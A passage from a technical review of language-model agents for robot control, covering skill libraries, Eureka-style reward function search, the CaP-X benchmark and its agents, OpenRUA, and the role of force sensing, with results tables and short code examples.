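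Notes can also save work on a different robot. Lu and colleagues gave another coding agent three notes from simulation, one for each task on a real two-armed robot with different software. The agent needed fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) on all three tasks. Success at lifting a can rose from 13 to 19 out of 20, and success with a drawer rose from 0 to 11. Placing a bowl on a plate worked every time with or without the note. The researchers chose the matching note for each task, so they did not test whether an agent could find the right one in a large library.

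### When ready-made skills limit a strong model

*Embodied Skill Bench* (2026) tests a broader kind of library on 100 LIBERO-Pro tasks. Its 250 skills include written advice and perception tools, and many of its action skills are wrappers around VLAs. Under direct control, each agent had no skills and chose every arm movement itself. In the skill-only condition, it could move the arm only through the skills selected for the task.

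GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11% with direct control and 63% with skills, and two other models gained about 20 points. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, fell from 92% to 61%. With skills, all four scored between 61% and 64%, probably because the same VLAs moved the arm in every case. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol directed the VLA to a wine bottle, but the VLA twice reached for the bowl beside it. GPT-5.6 Sol detected the error but had no other way to move the arm.

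Astra recovered to 85% when it could use, edit or ignore the skills and still control the arm directly. It had reached 92% without skills, but with them it used 14% fewer tokens and 12% less time. The skill-only runs were much faster still, taking 3.4 minutes per task compared with 20.5 for direct control. For a model this capable, skills mainly reduce time and token use.

GPT-5.6 Sol's success also depended on how the skills were chosen, ranging from 36% to 77% across five methods. Matching descriptions by their embeddings, much as Voyager did, gave 42%. For seven tasks this method retrieved advice but no skill that could move the arm, and all seven failed. The best result came from a fixed set of ten skills that used a VLA only for the moment of contact and ordinary motion commands for the rest. These percentages come from one run per task, so small differences mean little.

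### What happens as libraries grow

A larger library is more likely to contain the right skill, but the skill becomes harder to find. Most measurements of this effect come from language-model agents that do not control robots. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) cites a controlled test in which models chose the right skill 96–98% of the time from a library of 16 to 32 skills, 78% from 128 and 64% from 256. In *Skill-Use* (2026), by contrast, most of the drop came between one skill and ten, with little change up to 30.

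When the agent errs, it usually uses no skill at all rather than a wrong one. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) found the same pattern, and hiding the descriptions of irrelevant skills largely restored normal use. Voyager's retrieval has a similar effect, since it shows GPT-4 only five skills, however many are in the library. But a skill that the search misses is unavailable when the model needs it.

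The review *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) describes a larger loss: the success rate fell by 21 percentage points when small sets of helpful skills were expanded to 202 skills. The test used only cases in which every original skill had clearly helped, so the figure is not typical, and part of the fall may only reflect lucky initial scores.

A library's quality can matter more than its size. *SkillOps* (2026) reports tests of libraries that grew from 200 to 2,000 skills while the share of faulty skills also rose. One method lost about four points per thousand skills, but two others hardly changed. Weaker models may also build worse libraries. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), GPT-4o built up many narrow skills and seldom reused them, while GPT-5.3-Codex kept a smaller library and used it more often. Li and colleagues describe a robot experiment in which a model succeeded on 46.9% of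 attempts with no library, 42.4% with a library it wrote itself, and 60.6% with one written by another model.

Neither Voyager nor ASPIRE removes old skills, and ASPIRE checks each note only when it enters the library. An agent can also accept many skills without making progress. Li and colleagues cite a run of 123 rounds in which an agent accepted 57 changes to its skills, but the robot failed its target task in all 486 attempts.

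## How Eureka writes reward functions

A controller program can only combine movements that its primitives provide. If a task needs a new kind of movement, such as spinning a pen between the fingers of a robot hand, a language model can write a reward function, and a policy can learn the movement through reinforcement learning. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) does this with GPT-4. It tests each reward function by training a policy on it, then has GPT-4 revise the best one.

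People usually design rewards by trial and error too. Ma and colleagues cite a survey of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners in which 92% worked this way and 89% considered their own rewards suboptimal.

### Reward design as a search problem

Let M be a simulated world, with its states, its possible actions and the rules that lead from one state to the next. A learning algorithm takes a reward function R and returns the policy it learns in M, written A(R). A separate measure F, the fitness function, gives any policy a single score. The problem is to find the reward

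R* = argmax F(A(R)),

where argmax means the R that makes the expression largest. R doesn't have to resemble F. It only has to train a policy that scores well on F.

Training directly on F is possible but often works badly because F tends to be sparse. In one test task, a robot arm has to open a drawer, and F is 1 if the drawer has moved past a set mark and 0 otherwise. The search also treats F as a black box, which means it can submit a trained policy and get a score, but not the reasons for that score. Testing each candidate reward therefore requires a training run.

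Someone has to supply F. In Ma and colleagues' main tests, it came with the benchmark tasks, so Eureka automated reward shaping after people had already defined success. F can also make up for a poor task description, such as the official one for DoorCloseInward, which asks for a closed door to be opened.

### The search loop

Eureka gives GPT-4 a short task description and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the robot's observations. A script extracts this code so that the prompt includes the available variables, such as the positions of the fingertips. The prompt contains no example rewards for the task. Eureka instructs GPT-4 to write a Python function that returns the total reward and the value of each term.

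GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently of one another. Some crash, but in every test environment at least one of the first 16 ran. Eureka trains a policy on each working reward function in a simulator that runs thousands of robots in parallel on graphics cards, then scores each policy with F.

The software then writes a summary, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection, of how the best reward behaved. It lists the value of every reward term at regular points during training, along with F and the length of the attempts. The software then gives GPT-4 some standard advice. GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero. It should rescale, rewrite or drop any term that hardly changes, and shrink any term that is far larger than the others.

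GPT-4 receives the best reward function and its summary, then writes 16 new versions. The loop runs for five rounds. Ma and colleagues repeated the whole search five times for each task, producing up to 400 candidate reward functions per task.

### A reward for turning a cube

In one task, a simulated five-fingered hand has to turn a cube to a target orientation, then to another, and so on. F counts how many targets in a row it reaches. This is one of GPT-4's rewards, condensed, with the lines that it added in the next round marked:

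```python
def reward(cube_rot, goal_rot, cube_spin):
    miss = abs(sum(cube_rot * goal_rot) - 1) / 2
    r = exp(-20 * miss)
    speed = norm(cube_spin)                      # added
    if speed > 5: r -= exp(-10 * (speed - 5))    # added
    return r
```

`cube_rot` and `goal_rot` each describe an orientation with four numbers. When they are identical, `miss` is 0 and the reward is 1.

The first version scored 9.29. Its summary showed that the reward rose quickly to about 0.3 and stayed there, while the number of targets reached kept climbing. The standard advice was to change a term whose value stays nearly constant, but GPT-4 rated this one mostly adequate and added a penalty for fast spinning, meant to make the motion more stable. The revised version scored 10.43.

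The penalty doesn't work as GPT-4 described it. Above the limit of 5 radians per second, it shrinks as the cube spins faster. It subtracts 0.37 points per step at 5.1 radians per second, but less than 0.01 at 5.5. A reader can find this mistake in the code but not from the score. The improvement may also be due to chance, because Eureka trained only one policy on each intermediate reward.

### Comparison with human-written rewards

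Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came from the Isaac Gym simulator and included flying a quadcopter, making a humanoid run and opening a drawer. The other 20 required two robot hands to do things like pass an object or take the cap off a bottle.

The human baseline was the shaped reward function that came with each task, written by the task's designers. Ma and colleagues trained five policies on each final reward. They used the same learning algorithm settings for all rewards, and these settings had been tuned for the human ones.

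According to the paper's summary, Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83% of the tasks. That figure appears to include ties, since Eureka matched or exceeded the experts on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

The paper also reports an average improvement of 52%. It is based on a normalised score,

(Eureka − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|,

where each name stands for the F score of policies trained on that reward, and "Sparse" means training on F itself. A score of 1 equals the human reward. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, because a few were extreme. The drawer task, for example, had a reward that scored 11.98.

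The comparison gave Eureka an advantage. Its reward was the best result of five searches, all guided by the same F that decided the comparison, while the human reward was a single published function. Eureka's first-round rewards were on average worse than the human ones. The results are therefore good evidence that the search as a whole works when F is reliable and there is enough computing power, but much weaker evidence that GPT-4 can write a good reward on its first attempt.

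On the Isaac Gym tasks, GPT-4's rewards mostly correlated weakly with the human ones, so it was not simply reproducing known rewards. The correlation was lower on harder tasks. The drawer reward that scored 11.98 had a correlation of −0.30.

### Ablations and pen spinning

To test whether revision helps, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write 32 first drafts. The best of these did worse than Eureka did with two rounds of 16. In another test, they reduced the summary to the values of F alone, which lowered the average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks by 28.6%. The loss was larger for robots with many joints and sensors. With the weaker GPT-3.5, Eureka still matched or exceeded the human rewards on most Isaac Gym tasks.

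For pen spinning, Eureka needed a training plan that the researchers designed. A simulated hand first learned to turn a pen to random orientations, using a reward from Eureka. Training then continued with the same reward, but the targets followed a fixed sequence that made up a spin. The resulting policy spun the pen for many consecutive cycles. Neither a policy with only the first stage of training nor one trained on the spin from the start completed a single cycle. Ma and colleagues present this as the first rapid pen spinning by a simulated hand of this type. They did not try it on a physical hand.

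### A reward for hovering

Suppose a reward function gives 1 point for every step in which the gripper is near a drawer handle. An attempt lasts up to 200 steps, but opening the drawer ends it early and adds a bonus of 50 points. A policy that opens the drawer at step 40 earns 40 + 50 = 90 points. A policy that hovers by the handle for all 200 steps earns 200 points, so the learning algorithm favours hovering.

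Whether discounting later rewards fixes this depends on the discount factor, γ. With γ = 0.99, hovering is worth about 87 and opening about 67. With γ = 0.95, hovering is worth 20 and opening 24. The same reward code can be bad or acceptable depending on this setting of the learning algorithm, and Ma and colleagues give this kind of dependence as a reason to look at the details of training.

The code would run without errors, so the problem would show up only after training, when the hovering policy never opens the drawer and F is 0. Any candidate whose policy sometimes opens the drawer would score higher. If all 16 candidates had the same flaw, the summary would show a high score for being near the handle, almost no bonuses, attempts that last the full 200 steps and no successes. The advice for that pattern is to rewrite the function. GPT-4 could then reward the distance the drawer has moved,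 or raise the bonus above 160.

The drawer reward that scored 11.98 has three terms. Two are for closeness to the handle and are worth at most 1 point each per step. The third is exp(20x), where x is how far the drawer is open. It is worth 1 when the drawer is closed and about 2,440 when the drawer is open far enough to count as success.

This protection depends entirely on F. If F measured only the gripper's distance from the handle, Eureka would select the hovering policy and report a success.

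Tests that take less computation than training can miss the flaw. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system that screens revised rewards to avoid wasted training runs. CARD keeps attempts from earlier training and checks whether the new reward ranks successful attempts above failed ones. Since successful attempts are often shorter, it compares the average reward per step. Opening the drawer averages 90/40 = 2.25 points per step and hovering averages 1, so the flawed reward would pass. CARD would find the flaw only after training a policy on that reward and recording a success rate of zero.

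### Feedback from people

Some goals are hard to express as a fitness function F. To teach a humanoid to run naturally, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summary with a person's comments and had GPT-4 write one reward per round. The first policy moved forward in squat jumps. After a comment about this, the second waddled like a duck with its body low, and the third hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then added terms against hopping but dropped the penalty for a low body it had added a round earlier, so the person asked for it back.

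Twenty students who had not worked on the project compared videos of the final runner, which was trained using human comments, and the runner from Eureka's automatic search. A large majority preferred the final runner, although it was slightly slower. The comments were meant to require no expertise, but writing the last one required knowing what had changed in the code.

A person can also supply the first reward. In a task of pouring from a kettle into a bucket, the human-written reward led to success in 11% of attempts, and one round of revision by Eureka raised this to 91%. On all the tasks that Ma and colleagues selected for this test, starting Eureka from the human reward gave better results than using either the human reward or Eureka alone.

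Text2Reward, whose robot did not release its cube, also relies on human comments and writes one new reward per round. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot-learning techniques, Text2Reward's rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on most of 17 tasks. The method needs far fewer training runs than Eureka and no F to choose between candidates, but a person has to watch the robot and recognise what is wrong.

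### Planning with a reward instead of training on it

Language to Rewards, a 2023 system by Yu and colleagues, lets a robot act on a new reward at once, with no training run. *Weights or Skills?* describes the reward as the connection between a language model and a model-predictive controller. The controller simulates many short sequences of movements, carries out the start of the one with the highest reward, and then plans again from the new position. It needs a good simulation of the robot and its surroundings while the robot is operating, and it may miss a reward that lies beyond the short period it simulates.

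The language model in this system fills in a template that describes the motion, then turns the description into calls to reward functions that people have written, rather than writing free-form code. For a running humanoid in tests by Ma and colleagues, it produced just three calls, which rewarded a torso height of 1.1, a torso speed of 3.6 and an angle of 0 to the target.

This reward is very easy to read, but it can only express what the ready-made functions cover. In Ma and colleagues' comparison it had a normalised score of 0, meaning it was no better than training on F directly. Language to Rewards did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole but much worse on complex ones, even though its functions were partly built from the human rewards. It was already doing worse after Eureka's first round, when both had tried the same number of rewards. However, Ma and colleagues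 trained policies on both kinds of reward, so their results show the limits of the ready-made functions but do not test the planner.

### Real robots and the cost of training

A policy that works in simulation can fail on a real robot if conditions differ, such as when the real floor is more slippery. Engineers prepare for this with domain randomisation, which varies properties such as friction and mass during training so that the policy has to work across a range that ideally includes the real values. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) credits DrEureka, a successor to Eureka, with automating this step. The language model writes the reward and also chooses how much each property should vary. If the ranges are too narrow, the real values may fall outside them. If they are too wide, the policy may learn an overcautious movement or nothing at all.

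A model can also write the terrain on which a robot trains. In *Eurekaverse*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write obstacle courses for a four-legged robot, with new ones each round based on how well the best policy had done. The reward stayed the same. On 20 test courses, the final policy reached almost two more goals on average than one trained on human-designed courses, and it also worked on a real robot. A full run took about 24 hours on eight graphics cards but cost only about $15 in model fees.

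A Eureka run takes just under a day on eight graphics cards. Sun and colleagues tried to reduce this computation with CARD, which generates one reward function at a time and revises it twice, whereas Eureka generates 16 in each of five rounds. On 10 of 12 tasks, CARD's policies were comparable to or better than those trained on expert-written rewards.

Each revision of a controller program needs only one attempt by the robot instead of a training run. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite*, the trade-off is lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning.

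### MEMENTO: searching for programs

Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, adapted Eureka's search to controller programs as a baseline for their own method. In each of five rounds, the adapted Eureka had GPT-5.2 write 24 variations on the best program. MEMENTO used the same model, starting program and number of attempts, but divided the attempts between a chain of small edits, larger rewrites, and combinations of the best program from each. It also kept a list of small edits that had failed, so that the model would not repeat them.

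In one task, a simulated arm had to move a tower of four cubes between containers without placing a larger cube on a smaller one, which takes at least 15 moves. In the other, a household robot had to heat an apple in a microwave and put bread in the fridge. MEMENTO's programs succeeded in 97% of attempts at the first task and 100% at the second, while the adapted Eureka's programs never succeeded at either. In kitchens not used in the search, MEMENTO's household programs succeeded 78% of the time.

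These results show that repeatedly varying the best program was a poor way to search with so few attempts. They do not show that writing programs is better than writing rewards, because the adapted Eureka wrote no rewards and trained no policies. Sygkounas and colleagues did train neural networks with reinforcement learning on the cube task, and these also never succeeded, with either a sparse or a dense reward. This is closer to a comparison of the two approaches, but it did not include rewards written and revised by a language model.

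MEMENTO's treatment of F is more relevant to reward writing because GPT-5.2 wrote the evaluator that scored the programs. The model then improved the evaluator over five rounds in which ten model judgments decided between eight candidates. When Sygkounas and colleagues used the first version unimproved, the search never found a program that completed either task. The improved evaluator's scores correlated with real success at 0.92 for the cubes and 0.87 for the household task. A model can therefore write a useful substitute for F, although its first version may mislead the search. People still defined what counted as success, and the judgments that selected the evaluator took the starting program's success rate into account.

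### ELEVATE: training a missing skill

A system can also combine programs and rewards. In *ELEVATE*, Liu, Corcodel and Zhao (2026) had a coding agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 control a simulated four-legged robot with an arm on its back. The agent writes programs that call trained controllers, much as a Code as Policies program calls its primitives. If repeated repairs to a program fail and the cause seems to be physical, the agent trains a new controller and adds it to the library.

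One task was to reach a point 1.25 m above the floor. The agent's first program left the gripper 22 to 24 cm too low, and the best revision missed by at least 20 cm. The agent concluded that the arm's base had to be higher. It decided to train one controller to make the robot rear up and place its front feet against the wall, and a second to move the arm from this position.

The first reward for rearing up failed because the robot sat back on its folded hind legs, which tilted its body upward as intended but lowered its shoulders. After checking the reward terms and recordings, the agent changed the main term to the product of tilt and shoulder height, so that tilting alone earned little, and gave more weight to having the front feet on the wall. It also increased a simulated upward force that helped the robot early in training and later faded to zero. The final controller reached the position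 in every test attempt without help.

In simplified form, the program that uses these controllers looks like this:

```python
def wall_high_reach(target):
    use("loco_manipulation")   # the original controller
    face_wall(); fold_arm()
    use("wall_stance")         # rear up against the wall
    use("wall_reach")          # move the arm from there
    move_gripper(target)
```

Each switch has conditions written in code. Before the robot rears up, for example, it must stand still, 12 to 20 cm from the wall, with its arm folded. In one failed attempt, the robot had turned slightly too far from the wall, so the software blocked the switch and the robot stayed standing with the bottle in its gripper.

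The robot needed a third controller to get down, and the first reward for it led to a real failure similar to hovering by the drawer. The agent rewarded the robot for approaching a normal standing pose, and the policy learned to hold the robot's body level at standing height with its front feet still pressed against the wall. The agent then penalised feet on the wall and rewarded feet on the ground. After further adjustments to the posture, the robot returned to all four feet.

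Liu and colleagues repeated the whole process five times. ELEVATE succeeded in 99.0% of attempts over seven tasks, compared with 28.4% for a version of ASPIRE that could repair programs but not train controllers, and 23.0% for a version of Code as Policies. The researchers chose five of the tasks because the original controller could not reach far enough, and both alternatives scored zero on all five. On the other two, ELEVATE and ASPIRE were about equal. The overall gap therefore reflects both the value of the new movements and the extra computing that only ELEVATE received.

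Liu and colleagues supplied part of the training process: the simulator, the settings of the learning algorithm, some fixed reward terms and two templates, one for moving into a new posture and one for using the arm while holding it. They also set the ranges for domain randomisation. All five runs produced the same three types of controller, which shows that the process is repeatable, but the templates probably steered the agent towards them. In a separate trial with a box in the room, the agent trained the robot to put its front feet on the box instead, although nobody had told the agent to.

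On the physical robot, with no further training, the programs and controllers fetched a bottle from a high rack in 18 of 20 attempts and placed one there in 16 of 20. In both failed fetches, the bottle slipped from the gripper as the robot dropped back to the floor.

An average run used about 5.5 hours of training on a single graphics card and $287 in model fees. In Eurekaverse, almost all of the cost was computing time. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and the methods also use their resources differently. ELEVATE's agent revised its training designs one to five times per run and examined measurements and recordings before each change, whereas Eureka trains policies on dozens of rewards and uses F to choose among them.

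## How much human-written functions contribute in CaP-X

Code as Policies relied on a human-written function for grasping, and Fu and colleagues built CaP-X to find out how much such functions contribute. They gave twelve language models the same tasks with varying amounts of ready-made help, and compared the results with those of programs that experienced roboticists had written using the same functions.

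### Seven tasks and eight tiers

CaP-Bench, the main test in CaP-X, uses seven simulated tasks. In five, a single arm lifts a cube, stacks two cubes, wipes up a spill, rebuilds a stack in a different order, or fits a nut over a peg. In the other two, a pair of arms lifts a pot or passes a hammer from one gripper to the other. Each tier of the test has a fixed combination of functions, sensing and feedback, and includes 100 attempts at each task.

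| Tier | Functions | Object positions | Usage examples | Feedback between programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | Exact | No | None |
| S2 | High-level | Estimated from cameras | No | None |
| S3 | Low-level | Estimated from cameras | Yes | None |
| S4 | Low-level | Estimated from cameras | No | None |
| M1 | High-level | Estimated from cameras | No | Printed output and errors |
| M2 | High-level | Estimated from cameras | No | The same, plus camera images |
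| M3 | High-level | Estimated from cameras | No | As M1, plus image changes described in words |
| M4 | Low-level | Estimated from cameras | Yes | As M3 |

In the S tiers, the model writes one program per attempt. In the M tiers, it can write more programs after seeing the results, but the scene stays as the previous program left it. The models attempted the rebuilding task only in the M tiers, because a model that wrote a single program without seeing the scene did not check how the cubes were arranged at the start.

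With high-level functions, picking up a cube takes four lines:

```python
pos, rot = sample_grasp_pose("red cube")
open_gripper()
goto_pose(pos, rot, z_approach=0.1)
close_gripper()
```

With low-level functions, the first and third lines turn into something like this:

```python
cam = get_observation()["camera"]
masks = segment_sam3_text_prompt(cam.rgb, "red cube")
mask = max(masks, key=score)
grasps, scores = plan_grasp(cam.depth, cam.intrinsics, mask)
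grasp = cam.pose @ grasps[argmax(scores)]
pos, rot = split(grasp)
move_to_joints(solve_ik(pos + up(0.1), rot))
move_to_joints(solve_ik(pos, rot))
```

One neural network outlines the cube in the image, and another proposes gripper positions. The fifth line converts the best proposal from the camera's coordinates to the room's. `split` stands for a page of geometry that the model has to write itself, and `solve_ik` works out the joint angles that bring the gripper to a given point. So even S4 supplies trained networks for finding and grasping objects. The low-level tiers remove only some of the designers' help, namely the code that connects these parts.

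### What happened without the high-level functions

Average success fell at every step from S1 to S4, but each step changes something different. S2 keeps the same functions as S1 and only makes the object positions less accurate, so that drop comes from imperfect perception. S3 removes the high-level functions but adds usage examples to the documentation, so success fell despite some extra help. S4 removes the examples, which lowered success for almost every model. Fu and colleagues found that crashes in the low-level programs explained only part of the decline. Many other programs ran to the end and still failed the task.

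The high-level functions also ruled out some useful strategies. In the wiping task, one model wrote a program that used a pointing network to find the "brown spill" and passed the point to the outlining network. If that failed, the program searched for a "stain", then for "brown liquid". It could not have controlled these steps through a function that simply returns an object's position.

In S4, the human programs succeeded in 88.5% of attempts on average, and no model matched them. Seven of the paper's authors wrote these programs and could run and debug them for as long as they liked, whereas the models had one try and no debugging. The gap therefore reflects development time as well as programming ability. The programs for lifting and stacking cubes took a few hours. Those for the nut and the handover took two to three weeks each, partly because the programmers compared different functions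 and had to keep up with software changes. The 88.5% figure matches the average without the rebuilding task, where the human programs succeeded only 47% of the time. With that task included, the average is 82.6%.

### Feedback in text, images and words

In M1, a model could read its program's printed output and error messages before writing the next program. Most models succeeded more often with this feedback. The better models added print statements to show what the perception functions had found, or compared the heights of two cubes to check that one was on top of the other.

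Adding the camera image in M2 lowered success below M1's level. Fu and colleagues suspect this happened because models had rarely been trained on code and pictures of physical tasks together. In M3, a separate vision-language model used the images to describe in words what had changed since the last program and whether the task was complete. This worked better than M1 or M2.

A demonstration on a real arm shows what such a description can add. The instruction was to put a blue cube on a yellow one, but the cubes were stacked with blue at the bottom, yellow in the middle and green on top. The description included this arrangement and a suggestion to remove the green cube first. The coding model then wrote a program that set the green and yellow cubes aside and placed the blue one on the yellow one.

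The gain in M3 may not come from the text descriptions alone. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model in the test, always wrote them and also judged whether the task was finished, so a weak coding model received a strong model's judgment along with the text. Fu and colleagues did not try other describing models, which would have helped separate the two effects.

With this feedback, the high-level functions mattered much less. In M4, Gemini 3 Pro did better with low-level functions and feedback than it had in S2 with high-level functions and no feedback, and it could match its M3 results. However, attempts took longer with feedback. When Gemini 3 Pro stacked cubes, an average attempt took 20 seconds in S2, 61 seconds in M1 and 114 seconds in M3.

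### CaP-Agent0

Fu and colleagues combined the most useful kinds of help in an agent called CaP-Agent0, which starts from M4 and adds a library of nine functions. To build the library, they collected the successful S3 programs of all twelve models and had Gemini 3 Pro pick out helper functions that kept recurring. Most of the nine do geometry, such as converting a depth image into points in space, and one selects a grasp from above.

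CaP-Agent0 also asks for nine programs at every turn, three each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and a coding model merges them into one. The merged programs tended to include code for handling failures before any had occurred. In the rebuilding task, a program from a single query accepted an impossible grasp position near the robot's base, and the model added a check for this only on its next turn. A merged program was written from the start to aim 2 cm below the top of the cube if the grasp network found no suitable grasp.

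In the ablation, combining the parts raised success well above what a single low-level program achieved. The full agent averaged 68.3% over the seven tasks. Prompting it to act as a sceptical debugger lowered the average to 65.4%. The agent equalled or beat the human-written programs on lifting, stacking, wiping and rebuilding, but it failed all 100 attempts with the nut and 80 of 100 handovers.

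Unlike the human programs, CaP-Agent0 could write new code during an attempt. This advantage was clearest in the household task of picking up a radio. CaP-Agent0 succeeded in 56% of 25 attempts, the human program in 36% and a single low-level program written by a model in 24%. The robot often drove so close that it lost sight of the radio, and CaP-Agent0 then moved the robot to get a better view.

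### CaP-RL: training the model that writes the program

In Eureka, reinforcement learning trains the neural network that moves the robot. CaP-RL uses it to train the language model that writes the robot's programs. Fu and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and a method called GRPO. In its standard form, the model writes a group of programs for the same task, the simulator scores each one, and each program receives an advantage

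A = (r − m) / s,

where r is its score, m the group's average and s the standard deviation. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

The model trained with high-level functions and exact object positions, as in S1, so that perception errors would not lower a correct program's score. Fu and colleagues then tested it with estimated positions, in simulation and on a real arm. The table gives success rates in percent, from 100 simulated or 25 real attempts.

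| Task | Before training | After training | Human program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, simulated | 25 | 80 | 93 |
| Stack cubes, simulated | 4 | 44 | 73 |
| Wipe a spill, simulated | 30 | 93 | 100 |
| Lift a cube, real | 24 | 84 | 92 |
| Stack cubes, real | 12 | 76 | 84 |

Before training, the model wrote a stacking program that moved the gripper to the green cube and opened the gripper without ever picking up the red cube. After training, it wrote a program that grasped the red cube first. The new program also calculated the placement height from the sizes of both cubes, whereas the earlier one used a fixed 5 cm.

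The trained model needed no retraining for the real arm because its programs called functions with the same names, and those functions handled the differences between the simulated and real cameras and motors. This is good evidence that a small model can learn to use a given set of high-level functions, but weaker evidence about programming robots in general, because the model trained on the same three tasks and never had to work with low-level functions. The model also put a tennis ball on a cube, a task it had not trained on, but this was a demonstration without a success rate.

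### OpenRUA: a terminal and the robot's standard interface

The models in CaP-Bench date from 2025 or earlier. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) gave a newer model, Claude Opus 5, even fewer ready-made functions. The model ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with a terminal connected to ROS 2, the standard software that links a robot's sensors, controllers and programs. It had no neural network for outlining objects or proposing grasps. The agent's instructions were to find out what robot it was using, complete the task and check the result in its own way.

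For the nut task, the agent had to write its own perception code. In one attempt, it saved a depth image from a camera 2 m above the floor. Subtracting each depth from 2 m gave the height of every visible point, and the agent kept those between 0.825 and 1.3 m, which left the nut and the pegs. It then converted each pixel to a position with

x = (row − 240) · d / f and y = (column − 320) · d / f,

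where d is the depth at that pixel, f is the camera's focal length in pixels, and row 240 and column 320 mark the centre of the image. It checked the positions with a second camera. After the grasp, the gap between the fingers was 30.35 mm, close to the 30.4 mm it had measured for the nut's handle.

The agent wrote measurement programs like this in 97% of its CaP-Bench attempts. It also looked at camera images directly, usually about 14 per attempt, and often cropped or enlarged them first. Images had lowered the older models' performance in M2, where they arrived automatically at every turn, but this agent could choose what to look at and when.

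The next table compares the success rates in percent. ASPIRE is the system with a library of repair notes, here with Claude Opus 4.6.

| Task | Human programs | CaP-Agent0 | ASPIRE | OpenRUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 93 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| Stack cubes | 73 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Wipe a spill | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Fit a nut over a peg | 80 | 0 | 9 | 100 |
| Rebuild a stack | 47 | 89 | 100 | 100 |
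| Lift a pot with two arms | 94 | 74 | 71 | 99 |
| Hand over a hammer | 91 | 20 | 92 | 94 |
| Average | 82.6 | 68.3 | 81.0 | 99.0 |

OpenRUA led CaP-Agent0 by even more on the perturbed tasks of LIBERO-PRO, scoring 91.8% to 18.2% on the six task groups that both attempted.

Chu and colleagues call the design "zero-abstraction", but it still includes some human help, because the agent starts with six documents and six small tools. The documents give a recommended sequence for grasping objects and describe the machine's quirks, and one of the tools moves the gripper to a given position. On CaP-Bench, the agent ran that tool in only 3% of attempts but read its code without running it in another 41%. The tools therefore served partly as examples, much like the examples that separate S3 from S4.

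### The effects of the model and the interface

OpenRUA's 99.0% does not show that a plain interface is better than CaP-X's functions. Chu and colleagues took the other systems' scores from earlier papers, where those systems used older models. OpenRUA's agent could also take up to 500 turns and four hours per attempt, compared with about two minutes for a typical CaP-Agent0 attempt. The simulation paused during model calls. Other systems had different limits. *RHO* (2026), for example, reports 70% for programs that it finishes before deployment and runs with no model calls.

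There is better evidence for the effect of the model. Chu and colleagues tested several models on a set of longer tasks, giving each the same documents, tools and robot interface. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 24.0% of attempts, Opus 5 in 72.5% and Fable 5.1 in 75.0%. The stronger models were cheaper to use because they needed fewer turns. An attempt cost $22.40 on average with Sonnet 5 and $8.40 with Fable 5.1, although Sonnet 5 had the lowest price per token.

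ASPIRE's results support the same conclusion. Lu and colleagues kept the robot functions fixed and reached 100% with Claude Opus 5.5 on representative tasks from Robosuite, the simulator behind CaP-Bench. That figure covers only selected tasks, so it is not directly comparable with the 81.0% average for Opus 4.6.

CaP-X remains the clearest evidence on human-written functions because it varied them while keeping the models and tasks the same. It found that the models of 2025 depended on these functions when they had only one try. OpenRUA shows that a stronger model with time to experiment can write most of what it needs. The dependence in CaP-X was therefore at least partly due to the weaker models and the single try, and may not apply to robot programs in general.

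### Contact and force

The nut task has the widest range of scores, from 0% to 100%. Chu and colleagues attribute much of this to force sensing. Their agent could read a force sensor in the robot's wrist through ROS 2, but the simulated functions in CaP-X don't provide force readings, and a library of skills can't supply them.

But the human programs using CaP-X's functions succeeded with the nut in 80% of attempts, so a high score doesn't require force readings. In the one nut attempt that Chu and colleagues plot, the agent lowered the nut in seven stages and read the force after each. It found no sideways force, so it had nothing to correct. The agent's careful measurements of the nut and pegs, its extra time and its stronger model could all explain its 100% success rate. Nobody has run the same agent on this task with the force sensor switched off.

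Force clearly guided the motion in the rebuilding task, where the agent wrote a program that lowered the gripper until it touched something. In simplified form:

```python
start = read_force()
while height > lowest:
    height -= 0.002                    # 2 mm
    move_to_height(height)
    if norm(read_force() - start) > 1.5:   # newtons
        break
```

The sensor also registers the weight of the gripper, so the first reading is not zero. The program subtracts this reading from later ones and stops when the difference exceeds 1.5 newtons, about the weight of a small apple. The loop doesn't call the language model, so the robot can react without waiting for it.

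However, the agent read the sensor more often than it used the readings. In attempts at lifting and stacking cubes, where force matters little, it read the sensor 97% of the time, and its program used a reading to change the motion or determine when to stop 44% of the time. For the other five tasks, the figures were 86% and 67%.

Finger position was another useful sign of contact. In one attempt to lift the pot with two arms, the gap between the fingers suddenly shrank to 1 mm, which meant the handle had slipped out, so the program stopped the lift. The agent then measured the pot's new position, dragged it back with one arm and gripped the handle 7 mm deeper. The second lift succeeded.

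Contact also caused most of OpenRUA's few failures. Six of the seven failed CaP-Bench attempts were handovers, and four had the same cause. The agent had measured the hammer's handle at 30 mm but set each finger of the receiving gripper to stop 8 mm from the centre, which would leave a gap of only 16 mm. The gripper kept squeezing, and when the other arm let go, the hammer shot out and fell to the floor. The workspace documents included a warning against this mistake.

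## Evolving a whole program before deployment in RHO

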